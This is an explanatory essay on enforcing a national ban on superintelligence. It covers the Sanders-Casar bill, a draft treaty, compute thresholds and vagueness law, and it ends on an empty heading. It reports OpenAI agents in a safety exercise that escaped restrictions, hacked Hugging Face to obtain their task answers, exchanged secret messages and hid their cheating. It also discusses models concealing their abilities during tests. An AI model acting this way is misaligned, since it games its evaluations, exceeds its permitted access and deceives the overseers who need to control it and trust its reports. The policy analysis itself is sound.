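# Enforcing a National Ban on Superintelligence Development

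## What has been proposed and what enforcement requires

A national ban on superintelligence development would make it illegal to build an AI system that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. No country has such a law. The most developed attempt at one is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced in the US Congress on September 23, 2026. Other proposals are petitions or draft treaties, but these would also have to become domestic law, because it is states that arrest people, search buildings and close companies.

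Most of the public argument is about whether a ban would be wise, which is a separate question from how to enforce one. A country could agree unanimously that nobody should build superintelligence and still fail to prevent it if prosecutors could not say what counts as building it or inspectors did not know where to look.

### The technology a ban would have to govern

Superintelligence is still theoretical. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) follows the usual scheme, which places it beyond both current models and "artificial general intelligence", a system that would equal human reasoning. The systems that might lead to superintelligence and the way companies make them are already familiar.

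A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets those numbers by repeatedly running text or other data through the model, comparing the result with the desired one, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This process covers trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on smaller amounts of more carefully chosen material, a stage called post-training. Inference is running the finished model, as happens each time someone asks a chatbot a question.

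Training and inference look very different to law enforcement. A large training run occupies a few buildings for weeks or months. Inference runs constantly in many places, and anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can do it. Some developers publish their models' parameters for download. Anyone can run or alter these "open-weight" models, and the developers cannot recall the copies.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law bans a run or requires it to be monitored or reported. The Sanders-Casar bill uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to distinguish "advanced" AI. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers get perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would take about 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while 10,000 chips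 would take about a month and draw about seven megawatts of power, excluding cooling. Because chips differ in speed, proposals often convert a cluster into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same capacity.

Many enforcement ideas start with hardware because frontier models are trained on large numbers of specialized chips, and ten thousand chips are hard to hide. But developers can train models on chips they rent remotely from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The provider knows who pays and how many chips the job uses, but usually not what the job is. The number of operations (FLOP) used in training is also an imperfect guide to a model's ability, because as researchers find more efficient methods, the same number of operations produces a more capable model.

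### From open letters to a bill

Calls for a halt predate the bill. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio were among the more than 1,000 people who signed a 2023 letter asking AI labs to pause for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not, according to Sanders's Senate office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The labs did not pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, organized the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The Statement is a couple of sentences long and doesn't specify a threshold, an agency or a penalty.

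On March 25, 2026, Sanders introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), that would have stopped new construction until Congress legislated on AI's dangers. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee. On September 3, he announced a proposed ban on superintelligence, which did not yet have a full text.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, bases the sponsors' case on recent failures of control. The sponsors said that more than 1,000 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported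 that the agents were in a safety exercise at the time and hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment. The sponsors also cited promises by Anthropic in 2023, and by Meta and OpenAI in 2025, to stop or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards, and said that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honor them. Casar objected to voluntary commitments based on a firm's own risk tolerance, saying this "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported.

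On the same day, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a much milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams noted that companies would be free to ignore them.

### What the bill would do

The Sanders-Casar bill's central provision is a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines both by performance relative to humans and by the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. The ban also covers systems that show any of several "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are abilities the bill treats as warning signs, such as the ability of a system to modify its own functions.

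The proposal pairs the ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI, which would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). After that, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would have Cabinet rank and a board of scientific advisers. According to the one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and, if necessary, the destruction of a superintelligence. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies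 could be dissolved.

The last part would require the department to work with the State Department toward international agreements banning superintelligence. The sponsors' announcement also includes export controls and coordination with allies.

Ending the pause depends on a department that does not exist, so the Senate could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, and Congress could do so by refusing to fund it. The department is also supposed to enforce the pause, but it would have no staff to do so. That work would presumably fall to the Justice Department, which has few people who can read a training log.

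### Prospects, supporters and opponents

The Senate bill is S. 5493, according to the official copy linked in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). In mid-November that copy was still the text as introduced. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Passage by then is very unlikely. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) gave the bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far weaker AI rules. No other country appears to have a comparable bill before its legislature.

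Casar already seems to be planning for the next Congress. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A day later Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" limited to this might win some Republican votes in the new Congress. So the ban that eventually gets a hearing may be much narrower than S. 5493. It would still have most of the same enforcement problems, because self-improvement research happens on a company's own computers.

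Cappelletti reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, endorsed the bill. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said something similar in February.

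The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, is worried about superintelligence but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Earlier in September he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between President Donald Trump and China's Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also emphasized an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

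Trump rejects such limits. He told the United Nations the day before the bill appeared that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", that the United States was well ahead of China, and that it would stay there. He also opposes what he calls a globalist scheme to control AI. His officials had already made some progress on a softer version of this position. The trade publication Forkast reported that all the G20 members, at a meeting on September 1 and 2 co-hosted by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators just for AI.

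The race argument is mainly an argument against having a ban. If America stops and China does not, the danger remains and China gains the advantage. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear arms limits with the Soviet Union and that a president could do the same now. That answers only part of the worry, because the bill's prohibition and pause would bind American developers even if no agreement followed, and Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry had objected to this. The argument also matters for enforcement, though its proponents seldom mention it, because presidents choose Cabinet secretaries and set the priorities of federal prosecutors. A president who believed that the first country to reach superintelligence wins would have little reason to enforce a ban hard, and some reason to exempt the government's own projects.

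### A draft treaty with duties at home

The second detailed proposal is a treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It was published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the Sanders-Casar pause begins. Members would also track AI chips, check how they are used, and stop research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

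Although the agreement is international, each party does most of the work within its own territory, where it must "prohibit and prevent" the forbidden conduct. Preventing it requires much more than passing a law, including inspectors, records and some knowledge of where the chips are.

The two texts complement each other fairly well. Sanders and Casar say a good deal about institutions and punishment, but neither their announcement nor their summary explains how the new department would find a developer who did not come forward. Scher and colleagues wrote for governments that distrust each other, so they had to think hard about detection.

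### Four things any ban needs

The law has to describe an act clearly enough that a company's lawyers can recognize it beforehand and a court can recognize it afterward. Ordinary criminal law often applies only after harm has occurred, as with murder. A superintelligence ban can't wait for the harm, because if its supporters are right about the danger, nobody may be able to prosecute afterward. It therefore has to forbid some earlier step, such as a training run above a certain size, a worrying ability or a line of research. The earlier the step, the more harmless work the law also forbids. Reason magazine objects that the Sanders-Casar bill bans systems for what they could do and not for harm they have done. This objection seems weak in principle, since laws on explosives and nuclear material work the same way.

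The objection seems weak as a complaint about principle, since laws on explosives and nuclear material work the same way. It has more force against the breadth of the abilities the bill lists.

Someone outside the company must also be able to detect the banned act. Large clusters leave traces in chip sales, electricity use and construction permits, but a new training method may be only a few pages of code and leaves almost no trace. The OpenAI episode suggests that relying on a developer's reports would add to the delay, because the developer can take nearly two weeks to learn what its own agents are doing and an inspector would find out only after that.

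The sanction also has to deter. In the standard economic account, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, a rational offender holds back when *p* × *L* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *L* the loss that follows and *G* the expected gain. If a company expects superintelligence to be worth $100 billion to it and puts its chance of getting caught at one in ten, the loss would have to exceed $1 trillion, more than almost any company could pay. At a one in two chance, it would only have to exceed $200 billion. Better detection can therefore make up for weaker penalties to some extent. The size of these figures also helps explain why the sponsors chose prison and dissolution instead of fines. But the formula leaves out timing, and a sentence imposed after the system is finished comes too late to prevent its development.

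Finally, the law has to apply to everyone able to commit the prohibited act. At present, that is mostly a few companies with tens of thousands of chips, but it also includes their cloud customers, their foreign subsidiaries, and the state's own laboratories and armed forces. The group will grow as better training methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given result and new open-weight models give more people a starting point.

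## Defining the prohibited act

A legislator who wants to ban superintelligence can define it by its abilities, limit the computation used in training, or forbid the warning signs that would come before it. The Sanders-Casar bill bases its permanent ban on abilities and warning signs, and its temporary pause on computation. Much of the difficulty comes from a few words that a court would have to apply to a real system.

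### What the system can do

The sponsors' definition changed within three weeks. The summary that Sanders and Casar released on September 3 covers an AI system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

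The bill they introduced on September 23 is narrower in one respect. Cappelletti describes its first test as whether a system "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Stan adds that it must do so in most domains or tasks. So the bill no longer seems to cover a system that only equals people, and "most" has replaced "a broad range". The other test is slightly wider, because it now mentions the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment.

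The September 3 wording would probably make it a crime to build a system that does the work of an accountant, a programmer, a translator and a paralegal about as well as competent people do, and no better. The later wording probably would not. Many people in the industry would call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the earlier version came close to banning AGI under the name of superintelligence.

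An older Senate bill has a stricter definition. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT), requires that the AI meet all three of its conditions. The AI must be able to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended settings, match or exceed people in most domains or tasks, and potentially be able to change its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control. The Sanders-Casar summary follows parts of this wording so closely that its sponsors probably started from it. But they dropped autonomy from the definition and made self-modification, which is only one of the necessary conditions in the Senate bill, a warning sign that is enough by itself.

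The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a testing program at the Department of Energy, not a ban, and the department would mainly use its definition of superintelligence to decide what to look for when advising Congress. The penalty of at least $1 million a day depends instead on a numerical threshold for training compute. It applies to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations if they refuse to take part in the program, and to anyone who deploys such a system without taking part.

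None of these definitions specifies which humans to compare the system with. Suppose a system beats the median adult at 800 of 1,000 cognitive tasks and the best specialist at 150. It would count as superintelligent only if the comparison is with the median adult. The list of tasks is also arbitrary. If it counts programming as 300 tasks and looking after a toddler as one, a system that is good only at programming could beat humans at 300 of the 501 tasks needed for a majority.

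Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, avoid the counting problem by describing superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. If a criminal statute used this description, the defense would only have to find one task the system does badly. The description causes no problem in the treaty because its prohibitions apply to training runs and kinds of research, so nobody has to prove that a system is superintelligent.

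Nobody can run the disempowerment test. A prosecutor would have to rely on substitutes, such as how well the system breaks into computers, persuades people or carries out long plans in a simulation, and then on experts willing to testify that these abilities would together allow it to disempower humanity. Honest experts could disagree about what the same results show.

Sanders's Senate office described the target as "machines humans cannot control", but control is not part of either test. A company would break the law even if its superintelligence were perfectly obedient. Leaving control out is probably the right choice for a ban, because outsiders would struggle to verify a company's claim that its system will always obey.

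### Hard cases for a capability test

A developer may not know what it is building. Larger training runs produce fairly predictable improvements in average performance, but average performance is a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous abilities. So when a run begins, neither the developer nor an inspector can tell whether it is illegal, and by the time they can, the system already exists. A law could require the developer to stop and test the partly trained model each time the computation doubles. Between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP that would mean six or seven stops, which is tolerable for a run that lasts months. These tests would still miss abilities that appear only in post-training.

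The words "can easily be modified" are harder to make precise, because a change that is easy for OpenAI may be impossible for a hobbyist. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that developers increasingly estimate what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of searching for the model's absolute limit. A statute could similarly define a modification as easy if ten engineers could make it in 90 days for under $1 million. Those figures would be arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but a company could at least test against them.

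A model's legal status could change even if its parameters stay the same. Suppose a company releases an open-weight model, and after thousands of people have downloaded it, a student publishes software that makes it far more capable. Reason reports that the bill's ban on systems with warning signs covers possession. Whether those people have become offenders therefore depends on whether "system" means the parameters alone or the parameters together with the student's software.

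A criminal ban on systems that "exhibit" an ability has a gap, because a system that hides the ability in tests doesn't exhibit it. In the Hugging Face episode, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked. Concealing conduct is different from deliberately failing a test, but it is a reason to worry that systems might do that too. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts an AI's concealment of its true capabilities as "scheming behavior", one of the incidents its program would look for.

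Testers can try to get around concealment by briefly retraining a copy of the model on the task in question. This often reveals an ability that ordinary questions miss, but testers have to suspect the right ability first. The developer may also have a motive to help the model score low. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and run cleaner during them, and a company facing dissolution would have a stronger incentive to cheat than Volkswagen did.

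### Precursor characteristics

To address late discovery, the bill also forbids the warning signs of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, Reason reports. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and deployment includes use inside the company. The list includes the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. According to Roll Call, it also includes self-modification, deceiving humans, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

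Specific abilities are easier to test for than general superiority to humans, and they should appear while people can still switch the system off. To test whether a model helps people make weapons, for example, a tester can give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each group gets.

Some of these abilities already exist. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development work by August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".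 *Reason* concludes that, by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw what the leading companies make now.

That reading is hard to avoid if "automate" includes automating part of the work. But the clause would then also cover software that searches for good neural-network designs, which researchers have used for years. If "automate" means automating all of the work, no present system qualifies, and the clause would take effect only once what the sponsors most want to prevent had happened. "Greatly accelerate" might cover systems between these two extremes, but it needs a baseline and a number. Even with evidence such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, the bill gives a judge no way to decide whether doubling counts as "greatly".

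Deceiving humans is an even broader trait, since it includes a chatbot bluffing in a poker game its user asked for. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is narrower because its definition of scheming covers deception of the people who design or operate the system, which is the kind relevant to losing control. Self-modification needs a similar limit, because many AI agents write notes that change how they behave later, and some install new tools for themselves. The worrying case is a system that rewrites its own training or safeguards.

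Casar would face the same problems in the new Congress. A "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement would depend almost wholly on how it defined that term, which S. 5493 uses once and does not define, as Reason points out. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, avoids this difficulty by proposing monitoring instead of a ban. It would track how capable frontier systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own, according to a press release from Whitesides's office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Monitoring requires a way to measure that capability, while a ban also requires a threshold, and a few years of measurements would give Congress a better idea of where to set it.

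### The objection from vagueness

If the ban is worded vaguely, a US court could strike it down. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and to be specific enough that police and prosecutors cannot enforce it as they like.

The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a felon, and the government sought the federal 15-year minimum sentence for someone with three earlier violent felonies, counting his possession of a short-barreled shotgun as one of them. The statute's definition of a violent felony included any crime that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply it, judges had to imagine the ordinary case of a crime, estimate how dangerous that was, and decide whether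 the danger was serious enough. The Court held that this much guesswork made the clause void. It also rejected the argument that a vague law can stand because some conduct clearly falls under it, so the government could not save a vague superintelligence ban just by showing that it clearly covers some systems.

The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence would require similar guesswork. A jury would have to estimate how a present ability might lead to a system nobody has built, then decide how likely that path must be for the ban to apply. If the six listed traits are only examples, and people can also be imprisoned over an unlisted trait, this is the part of the bill most open to challenge.

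The rest is safer than a quick reading of *Johnson* suggests. The Court objected to judging the risk of an imaginary typical crime. It said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, and a jury in a superintelligence case would be considering an actual system and its test results. In the same month, in *McFadden v. United States*, the Court was not troubled by a law against drugs "substantially similar" to banned ones, partly because prosecutors had to prove what the defendant knew. The likely defendants also have large legal teams and could ask the new department for a ruling before they start, once it has the staff to give one.

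Supporters of compute thresholds reply that it would be simpler to prohibit training runs above a set number of operations. A company planning a training run knows how many chips it will use and for how long, because it has to pay for them. It can calculate the number of operations beforehand, and an investigator can check the figure against the records afterward. A rule such as "Do not exceed 10^25 operations without permission" therefore gives about as much notice as a criminal law can. The threshold also covers a system that hides its abilities during testing, because it depends only on the operations used in training.

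### Counting operations

The standard estimate for the kind of model behind today's chatbots is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 comes from the way training works. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

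A company that trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, was about this size. The legal status of such a model depends heavily on which legal text applies.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Text | Consequence above the line | The 3.6 × 10^25 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | Over |
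| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Prohibition | Over, by a factor of 36 |
| 10^25 | Sanders-Casar bill | Pause, then federal approval | Over |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce it | Over |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Safety disclosures and incident reports | Under |
| 10^26 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Compulsory federal testing program | Under |

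The thresholds differ partly because crossing them has different consequences. The European and Californian laws permit the models they cover but attach duties to them, so a misplaced threshold means some unnecessary paperwork or some missed reports. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress altogether. They argue that setting the threshold too high could be catastrophic, so they choose a low one. It is just below the compute they estimate was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP), and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). Their treaty would forbid anyone to train such a model again, while the Sanders-Casar pause would allow it.

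The monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP covers much smaller projects. At the speeds given earlier, a single H100 would reach it in about nine and a half months. A university group with an eight-H100 server would reach it in about five weeks, so many academic experiments would need approval.

A compute threshold also requires rules for counting operations. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. With the smaller figure and the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the published estimate. With the larger figure, it gives 6 × 10^25, well over the Sanders-Casar threshold. The law therefore has to count the operations that the chips perform and use the formula only as a check. It must also define which operations belong to the run. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning,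 in which the model improves by trial and error. This is sensible because post-training takes a growing share of the computation. A drafter would still have to decide whether to count abandoned runs and the computation that an older model uses to write training text for a newer one.

No counting rule can show whether a model is dangerous. A very large weather model could exceed the threshold, while a small, cleverly designed model could be dangerous and still fall below it.

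### How a fixed threshold ages

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computation needed for a given result falls about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, a result that takes *C* operations today will take *C* / 6^*t* after *t* years. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP now will need 10^25 in about 15 months and 10^24 in about 31 months.

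This severely weakens a ban that sets a fixed compute limit. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a developer could after one year legally build a model that would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP today. After two years it could build the equivalent of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model in the example, and after three years one that would now take more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the Californian threshold. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at their limit will be more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

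There is evidence that the higher compute thresholds are already outdated. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year used under 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. A law that covered only runs above 10^26 would have missed them. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that regulators would struggle to judge a run from outside. Inspectors would need the company's records or access to its machines.

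The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve, so it matters how quickly the threshold can be amended. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. California's technology department is to recommend changes to the SB 53 definitions each year, but the legislature has to enact them. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold itself unless Parliament or the member states object. When methods improve sixfold a year, a two-year delay permits models that would previously have required training runs 36 times larger, so the European procedure looks the most suitable for a ban. An American version would have a precedent in drug law, since the Supreme Court held in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that Congress could let the attorney general temporarily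 ban new drugs, with criminal penalties for those who make them.

But the state can't keep lowering the limit for long. To keep pace with a sixfold annual gain, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^21 after three years. One H100 could do that much computation in four or five months, so the state would have to police individual chips.

That projection may be too pessimistic. Researchers measured the rate behind it while the largest companies were spending freely on experiments, so it may not hold under a ban, and gains on large models may not carry over fully to small ones. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though he credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. If he is right, a limit on compute would also slow the discovery of better methods. It wouldn't stop that discovery, which is why Scher and colleagues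 would restrict research on algorithms too.

### Abilities added after training

A training threshold also doesn't account for anything that happens after the model is trained. Goemans and colleagues call improvements that don't come from the underlying model "non-model gains", and the easiest way to get them is to let the model work for longer. A model can write out thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and choose the best. The paper cites a case in which a technique of this kind raised Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

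None of this computation counts toward a training total. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if the 400-billion-parameter model generated a billion tokens working on one problem, it would use about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. This is less than a tenth of the lowest threshold in the table, which covers only training.

Tools and supporting software can also make a model more capable. Google DeepMind combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger in a system called Big Sleep, which became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Outside groups have built similar systems on models they did not train. Some gains depend on resources the developer never had, such as classified data on software flaws that a military laboratory could connect to a model. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized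 data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Even thorough and honest testing by the developer before release can therefore miss what a model will do once others add their own tools or data.

Longer reasoning can replace training only up to a point, and Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model still matters. A mediocre model with excellent tools is unlikely to become superintelligent. The danger for a ban is that one developer builds a strong model just under the threshold and somebody else then improves it.

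A workable statute would therefore need a capability rule to back up its compute threshold. If a regulator found that a system had a forbidden ability, it could order the owner to stop running the system, and disobeying the order would be the crime. This answers most of the vagueness objection, because the owner would have written notice of the system and conduct covered. It also lets the regulator respond to a new tool or a better way of reasoning without waiting for Congress to define it. But the order comes only after the system exists, and an open-weight model may have thousands of owners, most of whom the regulator can't identify.

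## What would stay legal

Both detailed proposals would leave most current uses of AI alone. Scher and colleagues would stop companies from making new large models but let people keep using existing ones. Sanders and Casar would eventually let approved companies make new large models, but their list of forbidden abilities could force some existing models out of use.

### Old models and small ones

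Under the treaty, a law firm could keep its chatbot, and a company with a 2025 model could go on selling access to it. Anyone could train a new model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. That limit is high enough to allow AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system whose predictions of protein shapes earned two of its makers a share of a Nobel Prize, which took roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train. Most spam filters and medical-image readers need far less. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring.

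If a rented H100 costs $2.50 an hour, then at the speeds given earlier, a run at the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP costs about $17,000 and one at the upper limit of 10^24 costs about $1.7 million. So the treaty would not affect most students, but it would stop a startup from spending a few million dollars on one large run.

The treaty's articles set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Without it, a developer could add almost unlimited new training to an old model. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the limit allows about 42 billion tokens of further training, plenty to teach it a company's style or a new body of law.

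Any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A small business could still run an open-weight model on an eight-chip server in its office. A company serving millions of customers would have to let inspectors in, at least until there was a reliable way to tell from the chips themselves whether they were being used to train a model or only to run one.

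### Charters and approvals

The Sanders-Casar pause starts at 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $17 million in chip time by the same arithmetic. Below that level, a company could train and sell models as it does now, as long as the models have none of the forbidden abilities.

After the pause, work above 10^25 could resume under the charter system. A company would need a charter to do this work at all, as a bank does to operate, and separate approval for each system, as a drugmaker does for each new drug. The charter lets the department judge the company's competence and security once rather than for every model.

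The charter requirement Stan describes covers sellers as well as builders. If that includes resellers, a small firm that puts its own name on an OpenAI model would need a charter, and so would thousands of other firms. The department would do better to charter only companies that control a model's parameters, since other companies can't change much that matters.

The timing of the final approval is a more serious problem. A company needs that approval only for public deployment, but OpenAI's agents got out during an internal exercise. The department's monitoring would help, though a company could still use an unapproved model for its own research for months. Requiring a second approval before the first large internal use would close most of that gap.

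A charter would not protect a system from the permanent ban. A system large enough to need approval would be legal only if it could not deceive people, hack computers or greatly speed up AI research. Hardly any general-purpose model of that size would qualify if the department read this list literally. Sanders and Casar provide for supervised removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. But current methods mostly teach a model not to use an ability, and a little retraining often brings the ability back. Chartered systems might therefore be mainly large specialized models.

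### Models already in use

The sponsors' summary describes a pause on development, which would let companies keep offering finished models. But it has no exemption for models already in use. The permanent ban also covers deployment, and the section on warning signs covers possession, so an existing model with a forbidden ability would become illegal when the law took effect.

The September 3 wording covered systems that only match people, so it might have applied to OpenAI's Astra model. Axios reported that OpenAI released Astra the same day and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. The software writer Kunal Ganglani (2026) argues in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that nothing on the market meets the definition. Brockman's remark makes that claim look too confident, and a model with just one warning sign would be illegal anyway.

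Congress could exempt AI models that were already in lawful use by a set date. It made a similar exemption in 1986, when it banned civilians from owning new machine guns but let owners keep those they already lawfully had. An exemption for AI would protect existing users and bring the bill closer to the treaty. It would also cover any existing model that was dangerous, so the department would still need the power to order a particular model out of use.

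### Which models each threshold would catch

Developers of open-weight models usually publish enough for outsiders to estimate the training compute. The table shows what would happen to a developer who wanted to retrain each of these models from scratch, leaving aside the rules on abilities and any exceptions.

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Sanders-Casar pause |
|---|---|---|---|
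| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^21 | No approval needed | Not covered |
| Qwen3-4B | 9 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Not covered |
| ESM3, a protein model | 1.1 × 10^24 | Prohibition | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Prohibition | Not covered |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | Prohibition | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 × 10^25 | Prohibition | Covered |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Very probably prohibition | Probably covered, at least the largest |

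The figures for open-weight models are probably right to within a factor of two, which is good enough for most rows but not for ESM3 or Qwen3-4B, because both are close to the treaty's upper limit. For closed models, outsiders must infer the figures from price, speed, the size of the company's clusters and similar clues, and they can easily be wrong by a factor of three or more. They may also tend to overestimate, as Kaplan's remark about Anthropic suggests.

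Suppose outsiders estimate a closed model's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the estimate could be off by a factor of three either way. The true figure could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, so nobody could tell from outside whether the Sanders-Casar pause applied. The treaty would clearly forbid the run even at the bottom of that range. A low threshold is stricter, but bad estimates are much less likely to affect whether it covers the largest models. Astra is very probably above both thresholds, though only OpenAI's records could prove it.

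### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

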